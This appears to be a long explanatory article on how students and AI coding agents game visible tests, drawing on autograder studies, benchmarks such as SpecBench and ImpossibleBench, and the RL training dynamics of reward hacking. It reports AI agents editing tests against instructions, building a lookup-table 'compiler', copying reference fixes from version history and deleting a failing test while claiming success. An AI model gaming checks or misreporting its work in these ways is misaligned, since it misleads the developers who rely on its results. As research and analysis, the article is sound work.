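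A student whose program passes all the public tests may ask for a release test. Marmoset then shows how many release tests the program failed and the names of the first two. For a poker project, it might report four failures and name testFullHouse and testFourOfAKind. Each request uses one of three tokens, and that token comes back 24 hours later.

In the example with ten yes-or-no tests, this rule lets a student hard-code the answers in at most six submissions. The student answers no to everything, learns two of the wrong answers, corrects them, and learns two more. If all ten are wrong, five submissions reveal them and the sixth passes. A cleverer student can also use the number of failures. If most of the remaining answers are wrong, changing all of them at once leaves fewer to find, which lowers the maximum to four submissions.

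Six submissions are three times as many as a student with the full list would need, but the delay caused by the tokens matters more. The search takes at least 24 hours, with three submissions on the first day and three on the next. With 40 yes-or-no tests, the simple method could take 21 submissions and six days, while a student with the full list would still need only two submissions. The search also works only if the program can recognise the tests, and Marmoset gives out their names but not their inputs. For Java projects, Marmoset stops student code from opening network connections, which could expose the test data.

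Honest students get more useful information from the same report, because they can tell from the name testFullHouse which part of the program to examine. The system's designers wanted students to start early and think before using a token. In a survey of 70 students, 49 agreed that release testing had encouraged them to start sooner. The study had no comparison group, because the courses were new and the researchers thought it would be ethically difficult to deny the system to some students.

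In the survey, Spacco and colleagues asked students whether they kept working after passing all the release tests on projects that also had secret tests. Of the 69 who answered, 17 chose one of the two points nearest "no" on the scale. These students took the visible results as their signal to stop, though they had not exploited anything.

Marmoset limits how often students can use release tests, but the number of submissions can still be very high. *Predicting student performance using data from an auto-grading system* (2021) analysed course data in which the maximum number of submissions for one task was 211.

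### Penalties and limits

Another approach is to penalize students for submissions that lower their grade. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, tried this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Students worked in pairs on a program of about 1,000 lines, which the grader checked with 42 tests. The instructors had noticed that pairs were using the grader in place of their own tests. Under the new rule, whenever a pair's grade fell from one submission to the next, they permanently lost half the difference, so a pair that fell from 89 to 87 lost one point. The instructors waived the penalty for each pair's largest drop.

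They compared 137 pairs under this rule with 163 pairs who had taken the course one term earlier.

| First project | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Pairs whose grade fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

The number of submissions nearly halved while the median grade hardly changed, so the typical pair had not needed so many submissions. A pair who submitted nine times was writing a real program and relying on the grader to find the mistakes. They were probably not searching blindly, because finding the answers to 42 tests one at a time from grades alone could take 43 submissions, even if each test had only two possible answers.

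The size of the reduction is less certain than it looks in the table. When the instructors introduced the penalties, they also removed a 12-hour wait between grade checks, stopped giving marks for how much of the program the students' own tests covered, and added basic "smoke tests" that students could run freely. Removing the wait should have increased submissions and adding the smoke tests should have reduced them, although only 14 students mentioned using the smoke tests. The earlier figure also counts almost every upload as a submission, because the records didn't show whether a student was requesting a grade or uploading work in progress.

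The ten-point drop in the mean grade is harder to interpret. Because the median barely changed, the drop must come mostly from pairs at the lower end. Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that students gaming the grader had inflated earlier grades, and that the new grades reflected what students could do. Fear of the penalty may also have lowered grades. About 50 of the 241 students who answered a survey reported stress. Twelve pairs said they had stopped at 90–95% to avoid risking a penalty, although none had yet used their penalty-free drop in grade, and one pair waited so long to submit that they missed the deadline.

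Those reports cannot account for most of the drop. Twelve pairs giving up ten points each would lower the class mean by less than one point, and one pair losing everything would lower it by less than one more. Adding the penalties, which averaged 1.45 points, explains about three of the ten points. The rest could be grade inflation that disappeared, or it could come from weaker pairs who needed more feedback but were afraid to ask for it. An exam or a set of held-out tests might have distinguished the two, but the study compared only grades from the grader.

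The obvious alternative is to limit attempts. At the same university's Okanagan campus, *AutoER* (Urazova, 2022) compared the two rules in a database course of about 180 students, using a system that automatically marks database designs. For the midterm exam, the course randomly assigned students either a limit of seven attempts or unlimited attempts with a regression penalty equal to half of any fall in the mark. Students with the limit submitted 2.32 times on average, and those with the penalty submitted 3.57 times.

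For the final exam, students could choose between the submission limit and the penalty for falling marks, and 80% chose the limit. They averaged 4.63 submissions and a grade of 70%, compared with 13.97 submissions and 63% for those who chose the penalty, one of whom submitted 54 times. Because students chose their own rule, the difference in grades may reflect differences between the students as much as the effect of the rule. Even with a penalty for falling marks, students can still resubmit many times.

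In the ten-test example, a limit of seven attempts can stop a student who changes one answer at a time, since that method can take 11, but not a student who sees the list of failed tests and needs only two. The penalty, five points each time the mark falls, also affects only the first student, whose mark will fall two or three times on average. The student with the list changes only wrong answers, so the mark never falls.

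### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

At the University of California, Berkeley, introductory students can run the grader on their own computers at any time. Lin (2020), in *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale*, reports that many now rerun it after every change to see what happened. He credits this with reducing frustration and helping students get unstuck, but warns that they may come to depend on it. Some courses have therefore limited how often students can run the grader. Others lock each test until the student has worked out its expected output by hand.

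Another Berkeley study gives good evidence that passing tests can mean little. *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) describes a course of 1,400 students whose first project was to simulate a dice game called Hog. For the hardest question, students had to write the main loop, which runs the game turn by turn and keeps score. Instructors supplied nine tests aimed at common mistakes. Once a program passed those, the grader ran a fuzz test, which plays 100 randomly generated games and compares the results with those of the instructors' program.

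Of the 1,355 students who attempted the question, 656 (48.4%) at some point had a version that passed all nine tests but was still wrong. Without the fuzz test, about half the class would have moved on with a faulty program.

Most of this was probably honest error. The fuzz test found 1,235 distinct errors, and common ones included forgetting to switch players, ending the game after two turns and misreading the tens digit of a score above 100. Honest students can therefore produce a large gap because they stop looking for bugs once the tests no longer reveal any.

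Even 100 random games missed some faulty programs, so some students received full credit for programs that did not work. When the researchers later ran every saved version on 1,000 games, the first 100 caught only 92.7% of the faulty versions. One mistake showed up mainly in game 546, the first to need the tens digit of a three-digit score.

The fuzz test follows the same logic as the counting example. Sridhara and colleagues recognised that students who could see the expected results of a fixed set of games could hard-code them. The grader therefore combined all 100 results into a single scrambled code and reported only whether it matched the expected one. A student trying to guess the results would have faced an enormous number of possible combinations.

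This protection also slowed debugging for honest students. The median time to fix an error that the fuzz test found was 3.4 hours, compared with 18 minutes for one found by the nine targeted tests. Some of the difference arose because the fuzz test caught subtler bugs, but the researchers also blame the scrambled output, which showed students that something was wrong but not what. In a survey during the course, 19% of respondents said they had spent more than four hours on such errors.

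### Whether repeated submission is gaming

Students may submit more often simply because each submission gives them little information. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, raised this objection to the usual view that frequent resubmission is gaming. They divided 46 students in a second programming course into three lab groups, which did the same three assignments with different feedback. The first group learned only what each test checked and whether it failed. The second also saw the expected and actual outputs, and the third also got hints for common mistakes on top of everything the second group saw.

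| Feedback | Students | Average score on each assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests failed | 16 | 70, 64, 80 |
| Also expected and actual outputs | 15 | 95, 86, 84 |
| Also hints | 15 | 95, 94, 92 |

The group with the least information submitted most often, especially in the last days before a deadline, and scored lowest. Hao and colleagues think these students were more likely stuck than abusing the grader, and that they kept submitting because the feedback did not help them. They argue that anyone looking at this group alone would conclude that its members were abusing the grader.

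The study is small, and each kind of feedback went to a single lab section, so a better teaching assistant or a livelier group could have produced some of the difference. The researchers did not interview students or watch them work. The scores are also ambiguous, because students who could see the expected outputs could most easily hard-code them. For programs of 200 to 300 lines, honest debugging seems more likely than hard-coding, but no separate test of what the students had learned is available to confirm this.

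Even so, the objection points to a problem with counting submissions. In the ten-test example, the student with the most informative feedback exploits the tests in two submissions and would look like an excellent student in the logs. The student who needs 11 submissions gets less information from each one, and an honest student with a stubborn bug might submit even more often. A high count suggests that the student is learning little from each submission, whether or not they are exploiting the tests.

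More recent data show a similar pattern. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (Zhang, Burte and colleagues, 2025) followed 199 students at five American community colleges through an introductory Python course with unlimited submissions. Over five projects, the average student submitted 66 times and opened the feedback 64 times. Students never opened 28% of the feedback pages but opened others more than once.

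Zhang and colleagues then examined every case in which a student scored below full marks and tried the same task again. The next score was higher in 38.46% of cases where the student had opened the feedback, and in 33.77% where the student had not. The difference is small and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0063), but students who read feedback may simply be more careful. More than three-fifths of attempts made after opening the feedback brought no improvement, so these students were much less efficient than the searcher in the ten-test example.

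The British Columbia results suggest that the objection holds for some students but not others. Halving the number of submissions did not lower the typical grade, so some of the extra submissions probably met no real need for help. But the pairs at the lower end did much worse, and unhelpful or frightening feedback is one plausible reason.

Looking at what students change between submissions would be more informative than counting the submissions. It is also practical, since Sridhara and colleagues ran 173,468 saved versions of Berkeley students' programs on 1,000 games each in about three hours, for $7.53 in server costs. If a student's score on the visible tests climbs from version to version while the results on unseen games stay flat, the student is fitting the program to the tests. If both climb, the student is fixing the program, however many submissions it takes.

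## How coding agents climb a visible test score

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build a small SQL database and supplies a specification, starter code with empty functions, and 15 visible tests. The agent reads the specification, writes a first version and runs the tests. Nine pass. For each of the other six, the test program prints the query, the rows returned and the rows expected. The agent reads this output, edits the code and runs the tests again. After a few rounds all 15 pass, and the agent reports that the database is finished.

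The agent's weights stay fixed, but the text it has to work from grows to include its earlier edits and the latest failures.

An edit that makes a failing test pass may fix the underlying bug or only handle that one test. For example, if a query that joins two tables returns the wrong column, the agent can fix how the database looks up column names or add a rule for the particular pair of tables in the test, and the next test run will show the same result.

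Agents also tend to get more information than students. The student in the ten-test example needed a first submission to find out which answers were wrong. In most of the experiments below, agents can read the inputs and expected outputs in the test file from the start, so they could hard-code every answer on the first attempt.

### Keeping the best-scoring version

For large programs, developers often put the agent inside an outer search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared three search methods:

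- Linear revises the latest version at every step and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line of revisions, but keeps the version with the highest visible score so far.
- AIDE explores several branches. At each step it picks the most promising version and has the agent draft, debug or improve a program from there. The agent sees the steps that led to that version but not the other branches.

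Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they had a stake in how it compared with the other two. But their most damaging example comes from an AIDE run.

Autoresearch and AIDE choose between versions of a program by their visible scores. If one version of a database passes 14 of 15 tests because it mostly works, and another passes all 15 because it stores the tests' expected answers, the search keeps the second, since it has no information about how either version passed.

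### What SpecBench measured

SpecBench, released in May 2026, has 30 programming tasks. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. Each task comes with a specification, starter code, visible tests that each check one feature, and held-out tests that each combine several. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a single held-out query might do all three.

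For a program c, the gap is

Δ(c) = v(c) − h(c)

where v(c) and h(c) are its pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the specification already requires features to work together, so the held-out tests ask for nothing new, and a program that follows the specification should pass both sets. The reference solutions do.

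The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with models from several other companies. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores were often far lower. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search methods.

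Since Linear never selects a version by its score, Claude Code's large gap under Linear must come from the agent's own revisions. Selection made more difference with Codex and OpenCode, but its effect was inconsistent. With Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out scores and Autoresearch gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap.

Gaps were larger on larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

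The researchers attribute the trend to the number of possible feature interactions growing much faster than the number of tests. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, so coverage fell from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. The trend therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of program size from the effect of sparser testing.

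Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, but even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that visible scores hardly varied with rank, while held-out scores were higher for higher-ranked models.

### Longer searches and more tests

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, as they would have if agents had begun with brittle programs and later rebuilt them properly. Under AIDE and Linear, the typical gap increased late in the search, and the largest gaps often grew too. Autoresearch's typical gap stayed flatter but never reached zero.

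An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, has clearer figures. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but the real aim was to train a whole model faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Some of that difference is probably not due to gaming, since a faster kernel does not always make training faster.

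The researchers gave agents extra visible tests that combined features, some of them about as hard as the held-out tests, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues think more tests help an agent that could have combined the features but had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

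The database result is less impressive than it looks. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. A gap can also shrink without any improvement in the program, because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

### A lookup table instead of a compiler

The clearest exploit in SpecBench occurred on the C compiler task. A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a computer can run. The 46 visible tests check features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions by giving the compiler short programs to translate.

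In one AIDE run, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, to find out what each should print, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" turned the input text into a hash, a short code that is almost certain to change if even one character does. It then looked up the hash in the table and produced instructions to print the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the 299 held-out ones.

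Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE discarded it in favour of the lookup table because the table passed 97% of the visible tests.

Codex wrote the exploit, and the search selected it as the final result. Selecting by held-out score would have kept the real compiler instead, but it would also have made the held-out scores a less reliable measure of performance on new tests, as happens when a holdout set is reused.

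### Exploitation or unfinished work

Most of the gaps in SpecBench came from ordinary programming failures rather than deliberate exploits. Zhao and colleagues inspected the finished programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs whose features failed to work together, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were the most common problem, especially among weaker models.

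On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of operation. Each piece passed its own test, but the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join, because the two pieces shared no record of the tables. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers accept that this was not deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of every positive gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking.

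A program can score much higher on visible tests than on held-out ones even if nobody has exploited anything. Suppose the visible tests check features one at a time, and each held-out test combines four. Suppose also that every feature works by itself, and any two work together with probability 0.9. Four features form six pairs, so if the pairs fail independently, the program passes a held-out test with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. It would pass all the visible tests and about half of the held-out ones, a gap of about 47 points. Most of the faulty dice games at Berkeley were probably honest failures too.

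The SpecBench paper gives figures for four programs that show how poorly the gap separates these cases:

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap (points) | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored answers |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features did not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepted invalid programs |
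| Codex's earlier compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 | Unfinished |

Claude's C Compiler was a separate project, in which Opus 4.6 wrote 186,000 lines of code under human supervision. Its developers tested it on GCC's "torture tests", more than 900 valid C programs, and it passed them all. It did badly on SpecBench's held-out tests mainly because 61 of them contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Claude's C Compiler accepted many of these invalid programs, which the torture tests don't include.

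This was a blind spot in the tests, and it may be larger than 14.5 points. SpecBench took 150 of its 299 held-out tests from the torture tests, which were not held out for this compiler because its developers had already used them. If the compiler passed all 150 again, its 50 failures came from the other 149 tests, a failure rate of about a third.

The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the held-out score, so a poor program can have a small gap. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero, and Codex's earlier compiler has the smallest gap in the table but is far worse than Claude's. A developer choosing between two programs would usually do better to compare their held-out scores.

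Held-out tests can also require details that the agent had no way of knowing. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark that takes its tests from existing software projects. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the specification did not state and the agent could not infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. SpecBench's reference solutions show that its tests are passable, but not that the specification contains everything an agent needs to pass them.

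The reason the joins fail matters for the comparison with students, because a student who misunderstands a problem is not gaming the tutor, though it makes little difference to a developer who relies on the database. Measuring how often agents exploit tests requires some way to rule out cases where the agent tried to solve the task and failed.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench*, an earlier benchmark, does this by changing the tests in coding tasks so that no correct program can pass. A "one-off" task changes one expected value. If the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to return false for 7. A "conflicting" task adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent is told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

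The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems that each need one short program, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects with many files. Agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of one-off tasks.

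The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instructions. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods. In one case, a test required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that compares equal to any string, so both checks passed. Other programs counted how many times the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time.

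Averaged over all models, letting agents resubmit raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Most of the cheating thus did not depend on repeated failure. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found something similar when newer models attempted the impossible contest problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 1.7%. In 16 of the 55 cases that Ghosh examined, the model had written its special case before running any tests. These agents could read the wrong expected value in the file and write code to match it.

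*ImpossibleBench* uses tasks whose tests cannot be passed honestly, but the cheating rates it reports depend heavily on the set-up. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No agent could do both, so it is debatable whether one that chose to pass the tests had defied the user.

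The strict prompt told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the loop kept returning failures for a fixed number of turns. When the researchers let agents end the session by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The OpenAI models evidently did some of their original cheating because they could not end the session.

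Hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible tasks to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. When the tests were read-only, legitimate scores recovered and agents could no longer pass by editing them, though they could still write special cases.

Some of the tasks also have unintended faults. A language model wrote the altered tests, and the researchers removed those that passed with the original repair or with no change to the code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, found that the alteration had broken the test file in 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones. Some of the files would not compile. An agent could fail such a task for reasons unrelated to honesty, which would tend to make the measured cheating rate too low.

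Even an accurate rate on impossible tasks would measure only how often an agent exploits tests when it would otherwise certainly fail, not how often it exploits tests it could pass honestly.

### Held-out tests and a model judge

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard but mostly solvable contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each came in a folder containing the problem, a file for the solution, a script that ran the tests, and a file of test inputs with their expected answers. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program, have the program read them from the file, or edit the test script. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and did not tell the agents about them.

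Blatant exploitation was uncommon. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI in none. The agents failed honestly far more often, on 21% to 37% of these problems.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers. In one, any pair of numbers that met certain conditions was valid, but for one input the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine problems, Claude Code to three and Gemini to two. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but these results contrast with those on the impossible versions of contest problems, where GPT-5 almost never cheated. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

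Claude Code also produced what the researchers call heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the clear problems. One program solved small cases by trying every possibility and printed 0 for larger ones, with a comment that the answer to most large test cases was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues put such programs in a separate category because an honest programmer who cannot solve a problem might also submit a best guess.

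They then compared ways of catching exploitation. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were reward hacking and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were false alarms, since three used a correct but slow method and one missed an edge case. The held-out tests also missed some bad programs, including three heuristic solutions from Claude Code that passed every visible and held-out test.

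A language model that read the problem and the finished program did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known case of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little once they had a judge. People reviewed all the flagged submissions but only a sample of the rest, so they could have missed exploits that no method flagged.

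This result does not carry over easily to SpecBench. EvilGenie's held-out tests were drawn at random from the same set as the visible tests, so a program that fitted the pattern of the visible tests would often pass the held-out ones too. SpecBench's held-out tests are of a different kind from its visible tests, which makes them better at revealing incomplete programs but no better at showing whether the agent was exploiting anything.

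Judges also have more trouble with large programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems, but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent was asked to stop some database code from using two outdated option names. An altered test required the old names to take priority, so the agent reversed its correct repair. It described the change as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this explanation.

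### What an agent's record can show

Some exploits leave no gap between visible and held-out test scores. Many coding benchmarks ask an agent to fix an old bug in a real project, and the project's version history may contain the fix that human developers eventually made. An agent that copies it has not done the task, but its program will pass both sets of tests. Failed attempts to find the answer don't show up in the scores either. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly all of them still searched for it, in the version history or elsewhere on the machine.

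Researchers have therefore begun to judge the record of an agent's actions as well as its finished program. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks. They called a pass unearned if the work did not show the intended skill, including when a weak test accepted a wrong program. They counted a pass as a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut and that the shortcut affected the result or was meant to.

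On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, researchers found violations on 73% of the compared tasks for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 11% for the newer Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in their access to the version history, so these figures apply only to the models under those conditions. Many of the violations involved finding the reference solution in that history, which a gap between visible and hidden test scores would not have shown.

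Deciding what an agent knowingly did is hard even with the full record. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 attempts into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31. Their automated judges gave the same answers on all 31, but the two researchers had no agreed answer for the other eight.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of a model's attempts at software repairs for suspicious behaviour. The review flagged 30% of attempts for fitting the program to visible tests. These attempts succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with an average of 60.0%. The model may have turned to the visible tests when it could not find the real fault, or concentrating on them may have led it away from the fault.

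How researchers count exploitation can change their estimate of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

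In ordinary use there are often no held-out tests, and the developer may see only the agent's summary. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent was converting a set of tests to a new format. It could not get one of them to pass, so it deleted that test and reported that it had converted them all.

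## How training turns test exploitation into a habit

When a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on test results, a shortcut that worked once may become a habit that the model applies even to problems it has never seen.

### One training step

Several of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same problem.
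2. A grader runs the tests on each attempt and turns the result into a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the formula for the comparison:

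A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is one attempt's reward, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. Its sign determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven are honest and fail. The eighth passes by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hard-coded program has an advantage of about +2.65, and each honest one has about −0.38, even if it may have needed only a one-character fix to work.

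If the eighth attempt had solved the problem properly, its advantage would also have been +2.65. If one attempt had hard-coded the answers and another had solved the problem, each would have had an advantage of +1.73. A reader could tell the two programs apart, but the formula uses only their rewards. GRPO has no equivalent of a tutor's rule that only a correct first response earns credit.

The formula also gives more weight to rare successes. When one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, but when half of them pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every advantage is also zero if all eight pass by hard-coding, so training stops strengthening the exploit but doesn't remove it.

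When some attempts at a problem are honest solutions and others are exploits, the result of training depends on which is more common at the start. As a simplification, suppose that training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor. If 30% of attempts solve the problem and 1% hard-code the expected outputs, the ratio stays at 30 to 1, and about 97% of attempts are honest by the time nearly all of them pass. If only 0.1% solve the problem and 1% hard-code the outputs, about 91% end up hard-coded.

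Real training is more complicated because all problems share the same weights, so training on one affects the others. This probably favors the exploit, since returning stored answers works wherever the model can see the test inputs, while an algorithm that solves one problem seldom solves the next.

### Partial credit

Some developers reward a model for the share of tests it passes, so that it can learn from problems it never fully solves. This resembles giving the student in the ten-test example a count of passes rather than an overall verdict. The count let the student find the answers one at a time.

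Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models, with 16 attempts per problem. In their main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but brought no lasting benefit. At the end of training, the model given partial credit solved 40.9% of new problems on a single attempt, and the model rewarded only for full passes solved 40.6%. With 16 attempts at each problem, they solved 55.6% and 57.6%, respectively. The full-pass reward also did better on Qwen3-4B, a small, openly released model from Alibaba (46.4% against 44.2% on a single attempt).

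The number of tests a program passes can be a poor guide to how close it is to being correct. Suppose none of eight attempts passes all ten tests. One program prints "no" every time and passes six. Another has the right method but a reversed comparison, and passes two. The other six programs pass four each. The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the program that prints "no" has an advantage of +2 and the nearly correct one has −2.

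Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no attempt had fully passed, and had a language model sort the failures into those that needed a small fix and those that took a wrong approach. On 57% of the problems, training would have strengthened at least one program with a wrong approach while weakening one that was close to correct. The wrong approaches included slow methods and ordinary mistakes as well as fitting the program to the tests, so the 57% figure is not a rate of exploitation.

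In a plainer case, *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to get the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" and then writing a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

Under the formula above, a reward of 0.2 can produce as large an advantage as a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the difference in size. If seven programs crash and one prints "0", the average reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The program that prints "0" then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct solution.

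With a full-pass reward, printing "0" earns nothing unless it passes every test. A model can still earn the reward by hard-coding all the answers, as in the first example. Li and colleagues measured how many problems the models solved, not how often they exploited the tests, so their results do not show which reward leads to more exploitation.

### An exploit has to be tried first

Training can only reward an exploit if the model tries it. If a model hard-codes test answers in one attempt in a thousand, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including an exploit, and a group of 64 has about a 6% chance. A training step that covers 32 problems with eight attempts each has about a 23% chance. If the rate is one in a million, the model might finish training without ever trying the exploit.

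In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how exploits spread during 325 training runs of Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient version of the function that ran the tests. In 20 runs, the prompt contained example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either the examples or a larger set of withheld tests.

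In those 20 runs, many of the wrong programs that passed the examples were genuine attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually became the dominant behaviour. One program was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid. It returned 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, other stored answers for two smaller grids, and 0 for anything else.

Genuine attempts with bugs earned the same reward as hard-coded programs whenever they passed the examples, so the reward alone does not explain why training favored hard-coding. It probably did so because hard-coding works on every problem, whereas a bug that happens to pass the examples helps on only one. The prompt may also have contributed, since its instructions were to write "the most minimalist" code and to pass the examples shown.

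Deng and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits. Onset tended to come earlier with more attempts per problem, as the arithmetic above suggests. But a model that exploited more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Starting with the easiest problems also made onset earlier, perhaps because this left the hard problems grouped at the end, where there were few honest successes to offset the exploits.

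Even runs with identical settings produced different results, because each run samples different attempts. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways of preventing exploitation, therefore calls it critical to repeat each experiment with several random seeds. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect argues that researchers should study reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

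The likelihood of an exploit is hard to measure before one has appeared. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and had the copy write out some reasoning. The researchers then gave the original model this reasoning as the start of its answer, which made exploits common enough to count, and corrected their estimates of the exploit rate for this. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

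### A few cheating examples in earlier training

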